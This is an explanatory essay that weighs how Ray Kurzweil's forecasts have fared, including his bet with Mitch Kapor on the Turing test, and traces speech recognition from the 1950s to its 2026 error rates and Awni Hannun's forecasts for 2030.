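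Kurzweil had some early success. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. He also foresaw portable computers with wireless links to libraries and databases around the world. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, the science journalist John Rennie objects that the second idea wasn't new. By 1987 the French were using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers, book train tickets and chat with strangers. But a prediction can be right without being original, and a bold forecast can easily seem obvious once it has come true.

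### Five scores for one book

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. He called three others partially correct, two about ten years off, and one wrong, though he said it was tongue in cheek.

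In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, published that October, Kurzweil (2010) divided the same forecasts into 147 predictions and marked 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. This is the score people usually repeat. For example, Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeating it.

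Stuart Armstrong, who had studied the 95 predictions of human-level AI, also checked the 2009 chapter. He counted 63 paragraphs of predictions and chose ten at random. He judged them as written but allowed them until the end of 2011 to come true. He rated five true or weakly true, four false or weakly false, and one partly true and partly false. If all 63 paragraphs share one underlying success rate, and every rate was equally likely beforehand, the estimated rate is about 55 per cent, with less than one chance in a hundred that the true rate is 86 per cent or higher.

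Because one judge had assessed only ten predictions, Armstrong recruited nine volunteers and reported their verdicts in *Assessing Kurzweil*. They rated 172 statements from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 meaning "cannot decide". A separate group, which Malo Bourgon had recruited through the website Youtopia, gave harsher ratings.

In 2020 Armstrong did the same for the 2019 chapter, which he split into 105 statements. He asked raters to judge them against the world of 2019, because the pandemic had just changed daily life, perhaps temporarily. Thirty-four people took part, 24 of whom rated the whole list, for a total of 3,078 judgements. They rated about 12 per cent of the statements true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and the rest, slightly over half, false.

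| Scorer | Year predicted | Number of predictions | Right or nearly right | Undecided or partly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong alone | 2009 | 10 of 63 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
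| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | About 66% |

The volunteers knew whose predictions they were rating, which may have biased them in either direction. One reader of Armstrong's first assessment proposed a better design, in which some raters would see "technology X will be ubiquitous" and others "technology X will not be ubiquitous". If the two groups' rates of agreement added up to more than 100 per cent, that would show how readily people accept any confident statement about technology.

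Even a fair score would be hard to interpret, because the predictions differ so much in difficulty. Armstrong thought that a success rate of 30 per cent was still far better than chance, but nobody knows how to calculate the chance rate for statements like these. The volunteers gave their highest marks for 2019 to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue. It's hard to give a forecaster much credit for that, though Armstrong pointed out that plenty of people in 1999 expected otherwise. The volunteers also gave high marks to a more impressive prediction, that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

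The raters were unanimous on five of the 2019 predictions, and they rated all five false. Most of these were about virtual reality, including one about a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Kurzweil had made many predictions that depended on virtual reality becoming good and popular, so that one mistake lowered his score several times. He would have scored better if he had written less about virtual reality, even with the same understanding of technology.

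### Three-dimensional chips and intelligent roads

Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be commonly used in 2009. He told Anissimov that this had happened and that many if not most new semiconductors were 3-D. Rennie found a 2008 market survey that projected 3-D devices would make up about a quarter of the memory market by 2015 and only about 6 per cent of the rest. In his October essay, Kurzweil claimed a 3-D majority only among image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, but he still marked the prediction correct.

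Two judges could agree on every fact about the chip market and still rate this prediction at opposite ends of the scale, depending on how they read "commonly used". It would get a 1 if the phrase means that several industries buy such chips, and a 5 if it means that an ordinary chip is three-dimensional. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suspected that Kurzweil calls a thing "common" if it is on sale at all, and "typical" if it wouldn't surprise anyone.

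Kurzweil's score also depends on how his predictions are divided. He wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that drivers could sit back once sensors in the highway had taken over. Local roads, he added, would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as one prediction and marked it false, for a score of zero out of one. The list that the later volunteers rated split it into two. One volunteer marked the highways false and the local roads true, for a score of one out of two, but asked why the statements had been separated when the second seemed only trivially true. Local roads were already conventional in 1999, so the forecast required only that they stay that way.

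Splitting a paragraph can therefore raise a forecaster's score without any change in what happened. Scoring it whole can be just as unfair in the other direction, because one wrong detail may cause several correct ones to be marked wrong. If four independent details each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only 41 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about such "burdensome details" in *Disappointment in the Future*, a December 2008 post that went through a list of the 2009 predictions. He concluded that Kurzweil had no way of knowing so much about the future, not that progress is slow.

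The predictions about wearable computers have both problems. Kurzweil wrote that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes, which was right, and that they would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He supported the second claim with music players clipped to blouses, computers in hearing aids and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, but a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket in any ordinary sense. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He rated this essentially correct, partly by counting each core of a multi-core processor as a computer.

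Kurzweil predicted that phone calls in 2019 would "routinely" include three-dimensional images sent straight to the eyes. This was one of the five predictions that every rater marked false. If he had written "sometimes" instead of "routinely", he could have pointed to a laboratory demonstration and claimed another success. He had similarly defended his 2009 prediction of displays built into eyeglasses by arguing that he had never said they would be common.

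### Wrong, or only late?

Kurzweil complains that his critics pick out his failures and ignore the rest. This is a fair reply to Anissimov, who discussed only seven predictions, but not to assessments that used a random sample or counted every prediction in the chapter. He also says that he made his forecasts by decade, so a prediction that comes true a year or two after 2009 still deserves credit. He adds that his critics say his predictions will come true decades or centuries late, or never, rather than a few years late.

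Lateness explains only a small part of the disagreement about 2009. Even without counting the 12 predictions he called "essentially correct", Kurzweil gave himself 78 per cent, while the more generous group of volunteers gave him 42 per cent. Most of the gap must come from how he interprets his own words and what he thinks the world is like. He was less generous with his prediction that people would dictate most of their text, which he marked "partially correct".

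Kurzweil's record looks better if his predictions are allowed a longer delay. In *Reality vs. Kurzweil’s expectations*, the economist Arnold Kling returned to the book in 2017 and found that most of the milestones for 2009 had been reached, many only in the previous few years, making them up to eight years late. He could think of only one that had come early or turned out better than predicted, the Kindle e-book reader of 2007. Kling chose his examples from memory and judgement and didn't score the whole list. His finding is compatible with the volunteers' lower score, since they had rated the predictions about four years earlier, before smartphones were used for many of the tasks that Kurzweil assigned to his dozen computers.

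Kling blames the delays on ergonomics and what he calls "cultural drag". He wrote that translation software might work well but people found earbuds and microphones uncomfortable, and that nobody had made a comfortable headset for augmented reality. As an example of cultural drag, Kurzweil expected parts of the road system to be reserved for self-driving cars by 2019, and Kling thought that engineers could already have done this but that the public wasn't ready. One of his readers added that a prototype only has to work under narrow conditions, while a product has to handle everything its customers do.

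Kling expected about half of the 2019 predictions to come true between 2025 and 2030 and the rest later still. His guess helps to distinguish two explanations of Kurzweil's record. If Kurzweil is ten years early, the 2019 list should be mostly true by 2029. If he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, the twenty years from 1999 to 2019 become forty, and the list should come true around 2039. Under both explanations the 2009 list should come true by about 2019, so it doesn't help to distinguish them. In 2020 one of Armstrong's readers gave the ten-year explanation a 15 per cent chance and the half-speed explanation 25 per cent, leaving 60 per cent for neither.

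By late 2026, several of the software predictions that missed their dates have come true, or nearly so. People can buy earbuds that translate a conversation and glasses that caption it. Kurzweil predicted that people would begin to form relationships with automated personalities, as companions and even as lovers, and many now do with chatbots. He also expected most computing to go to neural networks and to genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a kind of simulated breeding. Neural networks now use much of the world's new computing capacity, but genetic algorithms remain a specialist technique.

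Kurzweil's hardware predictions have been less accurate. He expected chips to be made of carbon nanotubes, but they are still made of silicon. He also said spinning disks would be gone, but data centres still store much of their data on them. Virtual reality has not become a normal way to meet people, as he expected it would. Driverless taxis have reached the public, but without the special roads he described. A few predictions came true and then stopped being true. In 2020 the pandemic moved most meetings and lessons online, as he had predicted for 2019, but most pupils have since returned to their classrooms.

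### A brain for $4,000

Kurzweil's forecast of cheap computing power is easier to check because he gave a speed, a price and a year. He estimated the human brain's computing speed at 20 million billion calculations a second, or 20 petaflops, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He wrote that the fastest supercomputers would reach that speed in 2009, and that a machine costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars would reach it by 2019.

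Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast came true about three years late. In 2010 the fastest machine, China's Tianhe-1A, ran at roughly an eighth of the predicted speed. IBM's Sequoia, which went into service in 2012, matched the prediction with a peak speed of 20 petaflops. One critic had called the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong", which seems harsh for a three-year delay.

Kurzweil's prediction for the cheap machine missed by much more. He expected $4,000 in 1999 dollars, worth about $6,100 in 2019, to buy 20,000 trillion calculations a second. That money would have bought five of Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards at about $1,200 each, with almost nothing left for the rest of the computer. Each card can do about 13 trillion ordinary calculations a second, so five can do 65 trillion, about 1/300 of the target. Closing that gap would take a little over eight doublings, which at one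 doubling every two years would move the date to about 2035.

Neural networks can work with less precise arithmetic, which lets each card do about 110 trillion calculations a second. The five cards then fall short by a factor of 36, and the date moves to about 2029. The result also depends on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. Hans Moravec's estimate was only about 100 trillion calculations a second, and the five cards come within a factor of two of that even at ordinary precision. Kurzweil's forecast fails because he used a much higher estimate, though nobody has yet shown which of the two is closer to what a brain does.

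### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In a Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 there would be widespread reports of machines passing the test, but that the trials would not satisfy knowledgeable observers. He expected a machine to genuinely pass by 2029. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet on that date with Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus.

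The bet avoids many of the arguments over the book because the two men agreed on the test's rules beforehand. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets them out. A committee has one member from each side and a third whom those two choose. It appoints three judges and three human participants whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three participants for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The computer and the participants may invent their life stories. No human taking part may have machine-enhanced intelligence, so the judges can't ask an AI for help.

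To pass, the computer has to persuade at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass.

In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil could have claimed victory, but according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he tried the chatbot, found it lacking and posted the transcript.

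Language models have since done far better. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in a public online game. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that GPT-4, with its best set of instructions, passed for human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent for real people and 22 per cent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled version with five-minute conversations, in which GPT-4 passed for human 54 per cent of the time and real people 67 per cent.

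In both of these experiments each player talked to one partner at a time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used Turing's harder arrangement, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to decide which is the person. After five minutes, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it had been instructed to play a humanlike character, but only 36 per cent of the time when it hadn't.

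Turing had also predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a separate prediction, not the pass mark for his test. GPT-4 reached the predicted level in the 2023 and 2024 experiments, more than twenty years after Turing's date.

None of these results settles the bet. If each of the three judges had a 73 per cent chance of being fooled, independently of the others, at least two of them would be fooled 82 per cent of the time. But a judge in the bet has two hours with each candidate, 24 times as long as in the experiments, and the committee can pick people who know how to recognise language models. In the 2023 experiment, players who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting the machine. They mostly relied on writing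 style and on social and emotional cues, both of which can be improved by instructing the model to play a character.

UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that models passed in conversations of fifteen minutes as well as five. Fifteen minutes is an eighth of the time that each judge in the bet will have. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) also reports a pass in Finnish, although only 36 people completed that experiment.

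In a film Kurzweil made about the singularity, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would win their bet in that case, but says that his own vision of the future would be "essentially correct". The 524 people who answered *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85 per cent.

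## Why did speech recognition take decades longer than expected?

Speech recognition took so long because the method engineers refined for decades stalled well short of human accuracy. The neural networks that overtook it needed faster processors and more recorded speech than researchers had in the 1990s. AT&T's Bell Labs built a machine that recognised spoken digits in 1952, but Microsoft did not claim to match professional transcribers on ordinary telephone conversations until 2016. Accents, noise and several people talking at once still cause many errors. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that people would dictate most of their text by 2009. Slow technical progress only partly explains why he was wrong, because most people kept typing even as the software improved.

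### Counting the mistakes

Researchers grade speech recognition by its word error rate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the field's main tests for many years, gives the formula in *ASR Metrics*:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose somebody says "It is very hard to recognize speech today" and the program writes "It is hard to wreck a nice beach today". The program has deleted "very", substituted "wreck" for "recognize" and "beach" for "speech", and inserted "a" and "nice". That is five errors in eight spoken words, or 62.5 per cent. When people quote an "accuracy", they usually mean 100 per cent minus this figure.

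Because extra words count as errors, the error rate can reach 100 per cent even when some words are right. In 2010 YouTube's automatic captions turned a physics lecturer's "Light exerts force on matter" into "like the search for some matter". Only "matter" was right, and the four substitutions and one insertion make five errors in five spoken words, a rate of 100 per cent.

The word error rate formula also gives every word the same weight, so dropping "not" counts the same as dropping "the". People don't achieve a rate of zero either. NIST found a word error rate of 10.3 per cent in the human-made captions of one of its test collections.

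### From ten digits to a thousand words

Bell Labs' 1952 machine, Audrey, could recognise digits spoken by a single person. In 1962 IBM demonstrated its Shoebox, which recognised 16 English words. *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) describes the early method as template matching, in which a machine compares the incoming sound with stored patterns and picks the closest. This works for a few words from one person but works badly for new speakers, and even one person says the same word at different speeds. According to *Intelligence is not Artificial* (Scaruffi, 2018), Taras Vintsiuk in Kiev found a way in the late 1960s to stretch and compress a recording in time until it fitted a template. Machines still could not recognise fluent speech, because speakers run their words together and can combine them in practically endless ways.

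In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research manager at Bell Labs, called existing speech recognition research a deception and a waste of money in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises his case. Pierce thought that general-purpose recognition was a long way off and that special-purpose machines could do very little. He argued that people take in only a small part of what others say and supply the rest from memory, which is why a native English speaker can follow a conversation on a noisy train when a fluent foreigner can't. A general-purpose recogniser would therefore, in his view, need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

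Bell Labs stopped its research on speech recognition and resumed it only some years later, when Fumitada Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Pierce was right about the timing for more than forty years, a better record than most of the optimists had, but his position also let him help make his forecast come true, at least in his own laboratory.

The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), took the opposite view and paid for a speech programme from 1971 to 1976. Its best-known product was Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University. *Implementation and Evaluation of multimodal input/output channels for task-based industrial robot programming* (2015) gives Harpy's vocabulary as 1,011 words, about that of a three-year-old. Harpy stored its permitted sentences as paths through a network and searched for the path that best fitted the sound, so it could not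 recognise a sentence outside the network. Vocabulary had grown a hundredfold since Audrey, but this made progress look faster than it was, because a three-year-old can also follow sentences that nobody has listed beforehand.

### How a hidden Markov model chooses words

The method that lasted came from another Carnegie Mellon program, Jim Baker's Dragon of 1975, and from Fred Jelinek's group at IBM. Both used a hidden Markov model, which represents speech as a sequence of states, each standing for a small piece of a speech sound. The states are hidden because the program has only measurements of the sound and must infer which states produced them.

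The model holds two kinds of probability, and engineers estimate both from recordings that come with transcripts. One is the chance that a given state follows another. The other is the chance that a given state produces a given measurement. States make up sounds, sounds make up words, and a separate table records how often words follow one another in ordinary text. The program then looks for the word sequence W with the highest value of

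P(W) × P(A | W)

where A is the recorded sound, P(W) is how likely people are to say those words at all, and P(A | W) is how likely the words are to produce that sound.

*Rest in Peas* (Fortner, 2010) gives an example of the first factor. "Serve as the inspiration" is about ten times as common as "serve as the installation", so even if the recording fits "installation" three times as well, the recognizer still chooses "inspiration", by odds of ten to three. That choice is usually right, but it is wrong when an artist is talking about an installation. Fortner notes that such errors tend to affect the rarer words, which often carry most of the meaning.

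Scoring every possible sentence is impractical because a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ sequences of ten words. The Viterbi algorithm avoids most of the work by keeping only the best route to each state at each step. If each word's probability depends only on the word before it, the program compares about a million pairs of words at each step, or ten million for a ten-word sentence.

None of this requires a model of grammar or of what the words mean. A researcher at IBM said, "Every time I fire a linguist my system improves." Counting was easier than modeling language, and it worked better as computers got faster and more text became available.

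Kurzweil and Baker each founded a dictation company in 1982. By Fortner's account, Kurzweil's software could recognise a thousand words after three years and 20,000 by 1987, but users had to speak one word at a time. Baker's company released Dragon NaturallySpeaking in 1997, which transcribed continuous speech at about 100 words a minute. Lippmann (1997) compared speech recognition by machines and people, and noted that commercial recognisers had succeeded only in a few constrained areas.

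### Small steps or a new approach?

In 1993 the US National Academy of Sciences held a colloquium at which researchers argued about how far this method could go. John Makhoul and Richard Schwartz reported that an ordinary workstation could now recognise continuous speech from any speaker in real time with a medium-sized vocabulary. Makhoul called this a "paradigm shift".

In *Speech Recognition Technology*, Levinson recounts asking how the best laboratory systems compared with people. Most of the participants who took sides thought the machines made about ten times as many errors. They expected small improvements to close the gap, and the resulting machines to look much like the ones they already had.

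Levinson disagreed. He compared the field to astronomy before Newton, when astronomers could predict the planets' positions ever more accurately by adding circles to circles, without knowing what forces moved the planets. He thought speech researchers were likewise improving transcription when they should have been working on meaning, and that if a machine could extract the meaning, the words would follow. He also repeated Hubert Dreyfus's warning that climbing a tree is a step towards the moon, but progress ends at the top of the tree. He expected "painfully slow" improvement and then, in 40 to 50 years (between 2033 and 2043), human-level recognition everywhere.

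The majority's hopes were reasonable given the figures of the time. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate on NIST's test of broadcast news fell from 16.2 per cent to 13.5 per cent in a year, a drop of one sixth. Thirteen such years would cut errors more than tenfold. But one good year is weak evidence about progress a decade later, and a newsreader's speech was much easier for machines to recognise than a telephone conversation between two friends.

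Levinson had also noticed that a test can easily make a program seem better than it is. Some participants said that the best programs were nearly as good as people on a standard test in which callers asked about flights. He replied that researchers had tailored the task to what programs could already do. Scaruffi writes that the error rate had fallen to human levels by the end of that project, in 1994. Nobody claimed the same for open conversation until 2016.

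### Did accuracy flat-line in 2001?

In the spring of 2010 the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead. He wrote that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001, before reaching human levels". It had stuck at 80 per cent, while people reached up to 98 per cent, and he said more data and computing power had made no difference. He blamed the statistical method, which treated words only as sounds with probabilities, and said DARPA had moved its money elsewhere.

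His evidence was the Switchboard curve on a NIST chart of the lowest error rates in its tests over the years. Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls between strangers. When the economics blog EconLog (2010) repeated the claim, a reader, Mark Bahner, objected that the Switchboard curve ended in 2002. It therefore can't show that accuracy was flat for the following eight years. Bahner added that the chart had another curve for conversational speech, which ran to 2004 with error rates still falling.

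NIST's pages mostly support Fortner's dates. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* records that a new series of tests began in April 2002. Fortner wrote that NIST last tested conversational speech that year, but NIST tested telephone conversations again in the spring of 2003 and planned similar tasks for March 2004. Comparing the curves requires some care because a new set of recordings may be easier or harder than the old one. Fortner also cited Carnegie Mellon researchers who looked again in 2006 and found no change, but the chart can't be used to check that finding.

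Dictation software was getting better. In Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, the programmer Jeff Atwood agreed with Fortner but included a small experiment in which accuracy improved. In 2004 Mike Bliss read his computer a 63-word poem, and it got 16 words wrong, including "oven" for "understand". In 2008, after he spent five minutes training the software on his voice, it got two wrong. This was only one voice and one poem, and the training may account for much of the gain, but the error rate fell from 25 per cent to 3 per cent.

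Later systems passed the 80 per cent ceiling. IBM's researchers went back to NIST's old telephone recordings, partly because almost nobody had used them for a decade and so nobody could have tuned a system to them. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) report in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* that a single neural network got 10.7 per cent of the words wrong on the 2002 set and 10.1 per cent on the 2004 set.

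Fortner had a stronger case when he said that the existing approach was reaching its limits. But he wrongly assumed that further progress required a machine that understood language as people do, which he thought nobody knew how to build. He mentioned that Microsoft Research's speech group no longer had any project aimed at human-level recognition, but six years later Microsoft Research announced that it had achieved it.

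### The claim of human parity

By Scaruffi's account, Tom Martin at RCA Laboratories used neural networks for speech recognition in 1964, and Alex Waibel designed a network in 1989 for sounds that unfold over time. But for decades, neural networks failed to beat hidden Markov models on large vocabularies. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto published promising results in 2009, and Microsoft followed in 2011 with results on telephone conversations. From 2012, deep networks began to replace the older method of matching sounds to states in hidden Markov models.

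The older models described the typical sound of each state with a blend of bell-shaped curves. A network instead takes in a longer stretch of sound and learns from examples which features matter. Similar networks also took over much of the prediction of the next word, since they can use everything said so far instead of only the last few words. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021) attributes their success to large collections of transcribed speech, faster graphics processors and better training methods. The amounts of data and computing were modest in 2017, when IBM trained on just under 2,000 hours of telephone calls and took about two weeks to train one of its models on a single graphics processor.

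Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) made Microsoft's claim in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. Researchers had long cited 4 per cent as the human error rate on Switchboard, but the figure came from a "personal communication" that nobody could trace. So the Microsoft team added the test recordings, without comment, to the weekly batch it sent to a transcription company. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected it. They got 5.9 per cent of the words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3 per cent on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system got 5.8 and 11.0 per cent wrong. The Switchboard set has about 21,400 words, so the system made about twenty fewer errors on it than the transcribers did.

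Saon and colleagues at IBM tried to confirm the human figures and couldn't. They hired three transcribers, who listened to each recording three or four times, and a fourth who checked their work. The best transcriber got 5.1 per cent of the words wrong on Switchboard and 6.8 per cent on CallHome. IBM's system, at 5.5 and 10.3 per cent, was slightly better than Microsoft's but still worse than the best transcriber. The team also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the standard training recordings, which helps a system that is good at memorising voices.

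Both human figures are valid, but Microsoft measured professionals doing routine work, while IBM measured professionals taking great care. So by 2016, machines matched routine human work on calls between strangers but were well behind careful listeners on calls between friends.

Both sides of the 1993 dispute were partly right. Levinson was right that refining the existing models wouldn't be enough, but he was wrong about what was needed, because the improvement came from better transcription and not from a theory of meaning. The majority had expected successful systems to resemble their own. Microsoft's system did still multiply a score for the sound by a score for the words and search for the best-scoring sequence, though neural networks did most of the scoring. Other groups were already abandoning that design, and by the end of 2014 Andrew Ng's team at Stanford had built a system without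 any hidden Markov model.

A forecaster could not have used the error curves to predict when speech recognition would match humans. On Fortner's figures, the error rate on conversation fell from about 50 per cent in 1995 to 20 per cent in 2001. If it had kept falling by the same proportion each year, it would have reached Microsoft's figure for human error in 2009. Anyone who extended the flat stretch after 2001 would have concluded that it would never get there. The later gains came from neural networks, which had done worse than other methods for decades, and few people in 2001 had a good reason to expect them to succeed. Predicting their success would have required knowing how much data and computing power they needed to work well, which nobody knew until somebody tried.

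### Error rates in 2026

The best systems now make few mistakes on clear speech, and many more when conditions get worse.

| Kind of English speech | Word error rate | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clearly read | About 2–3% | Developers' results for two strong open models |
| Mixed short recordings | 5.4% | Best average on a public leaderboard, March 2026 |
| Long recordings such as talks, interviews and company calls | 7.3% | Best average on the same leaderboard |
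| Noisy places | 14–15% | A developer's test of its own system |
| Canadian and Indian accents | 3.6% and 19.0% | One widely used model, Whisper large-v3 |
| Nepali accents | About 38% | The two strong models from the first row |
| Meetings and dinner parties, one distant microphone | 47% | Best average of eight systems, counting words credited to the wrong person as errors |

The leaderboard figures come from *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which compares 86 systems from 26 organisations. At least six of the ten most accurate systems on short recordings use a large language model to write out the words. This partly supports Pierce's view. Recognition did need a great deal of knowledge about what people are likely to say, but engineers supplied it without first building a machine with a native speaker's intelligence.

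The averages probably make the systems look better than they are. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) reports several checks on 11 systems from the leaderboard. In one, testers silenced names and numbers in a well-known set of recordings, and some systems wrote down the missing words anyway. In another, they used recordings whose official transcripts are wrong, and some systems reproduced the mistakes. Those systems mostly transcribed the correct words when a generic synthetic voice read them. Most of the 11 showed signs of overfitting to the public tests in at least one check.

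Accents make a larger difference than the choice of system. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) used recordings of 57 people, and the strongest models it tested got nearly 40 per cent of words wrong, compared with the 20 per cent that Fortner had complained about. These weren't the newest models, so the best systems may do better. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports an error rate of 15.1 per cent for one model on English recordings from noisy places, and 14.2 per cent when the developers passed some clips to a second model.

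Newer systems make fewer errors for most groups, but gaps between the groups remain. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposal for handling emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites an earlier test of five commercial systems in which the average error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for White speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports error rates of 8.5 per cent for Black speakers and 2.8 per cent for White speakers for a model from Alibaba. The comparison is rough because the recordings differ, but the gap has shrunk from 16 percentage points to about 6, while the error rate for Black speakers has gone from about twice the rate for White speakers to about three times.

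Training on more recordings reduces errors, but slowly. OpenAI's largest Whisper model got 89 per cent of words wrong in Jamaican Patois, and researchers cut this to 30 per cent by training a smaller version on Patois speech. According to the formula they worked out, doubling the recordings removes about 17 per cent of the errors, so halving the errors takes about 13 times as much speech.

Group conversation remains the hardest case. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) tested eight systems on 129 office meetings, on the same meetings with added noise, and on two dinner parties. About 30 per cent of the speech in the meetings overlapped. The system from the researchers' own company had the lowest average error rate, 47 per cent, and the runner-up had 55 per cent. This measure is stricter than the ordinary error rate because a system must also recognise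 each person from one meeting to the next.

### Awni Hannun's forecasts for 2030

In August 2021 the speech researcher Awni Hannun published forecasts for the end of the decade and warned that many would prove wrong. They are a useful test because he knew the field well and gave his reasons. These verdicts are provisional because four years remain.

| Forecast for 2030 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
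| Models that learn from untranscribed speech, and pretrained models generally, are here to stay | Half right. Developers often start from pretrained models, but the best system of the first kind ranked 53rd on the leaderboard |
| Most recognition happens on the user's own device or near it | Open. Small models are good enough, but companies' online services lead on long recordings |
| Devices commonly train models themselves | Little sign yet |
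| Sparse models, with most connections set to zero, become a key line of research | Little sign yet. The fastest systems on the leaderboard use simpler decoders instead |
| Researchers lose interest in lowering error rates on common benchmarks | Wrong so far |
| Recognisers pass on a graph of possible wordings instead of one transcript | Wrong in form. Some systems feed the sound into a language model |
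| Models adapt deeply to each user | Open |
| Machines do 99 per cent of transcription work | Likely |
| Voice assistants improve only incrementally | Too cautious |

Hannun expected researchers to lose interest in benchmarks because lower error rates no longer meant more useful products. Machines had already beaten professional transcribers on the two most popular benchmarks, but people still understood speech better in most settings. His reasoning holds up well, and some researchers have acted on it by testing systems on noisy speech, accents and meetings. But companies still compete for the top of a leaderboard whose leading systems are a tenth of a percentage point apart.

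Hannun's mistaken forecast about voice assistants is more instructive. He correctly argued that recognising words was no longer the main obstacle, and that assistants now failed because they couldn't understand language or keep up a conversation. But he didn't expect anybody to solve those problems by 2030. Fluent chatbots reached the public the year after he wrote this, and companies have since given them voices. Hannun had even included a graph showing why technology forecasts tend to be too optimistic at first and too pessimistic later, but knowing this pattern didn't tell him which of his own forecasts would follow it. Levinson had also described the pattern in his account of the 1993 colloquium.

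### Why people kept typing

Kurzweil forecast that people would dictate most of their text by 2009. For that to happen, speech recognition software had to become accurate, and people had to prefer it to a keyboard.

Speech recognition became accurate nearly as early as expected, at least for a patient user in a quiet room. Bahner cited a claim by Nuance, which had bought Dragon, that version 9 of the software was 99 per cent accurate from the start, whereas users of the 2004 version first had to read a prepared script aloud. Companies choose favourable conditions for such figures, but even with a much higher error rate, dictation would have been quicker than typing for some people.

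Someone who speaks 100 words a minute and types 40 needs 150 seconds to type 100 words. Dictating them takes 60 seconds, plus the time spent correcting errors. If each error takes ten seconds to find and fix, the total is 260 seconds at a 20 per cent error rate and 110 seconds at 5 per cent. Dictation is faster for this person when the error rate is below 9 per cent. For someone who types 70 words a minute, the rate has to be below about 3 per cent, so software that greatly helps a slow typist could slow down a fast one.

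*Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore, Li and Liao, 2016) reported a survey of the general public in which most users still preferred typing to talking. They cited accuracy, privacy and the need to be online as the main obstacles. Atwood doubted that even perfect recognition would change this. He argued that most people ramble when they speak, and that an office full of people talking to their computers would be unbearable.

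Many people now talk to their phones, cars and chatbots every day. Recent figures on how much text they dictate are hard to find, but the keyboard is still the normal way to write at work and at school. Kurzweil's forecast is therefore 17 years overdue, and more accurate speech recognition may not be enough to make it come true.

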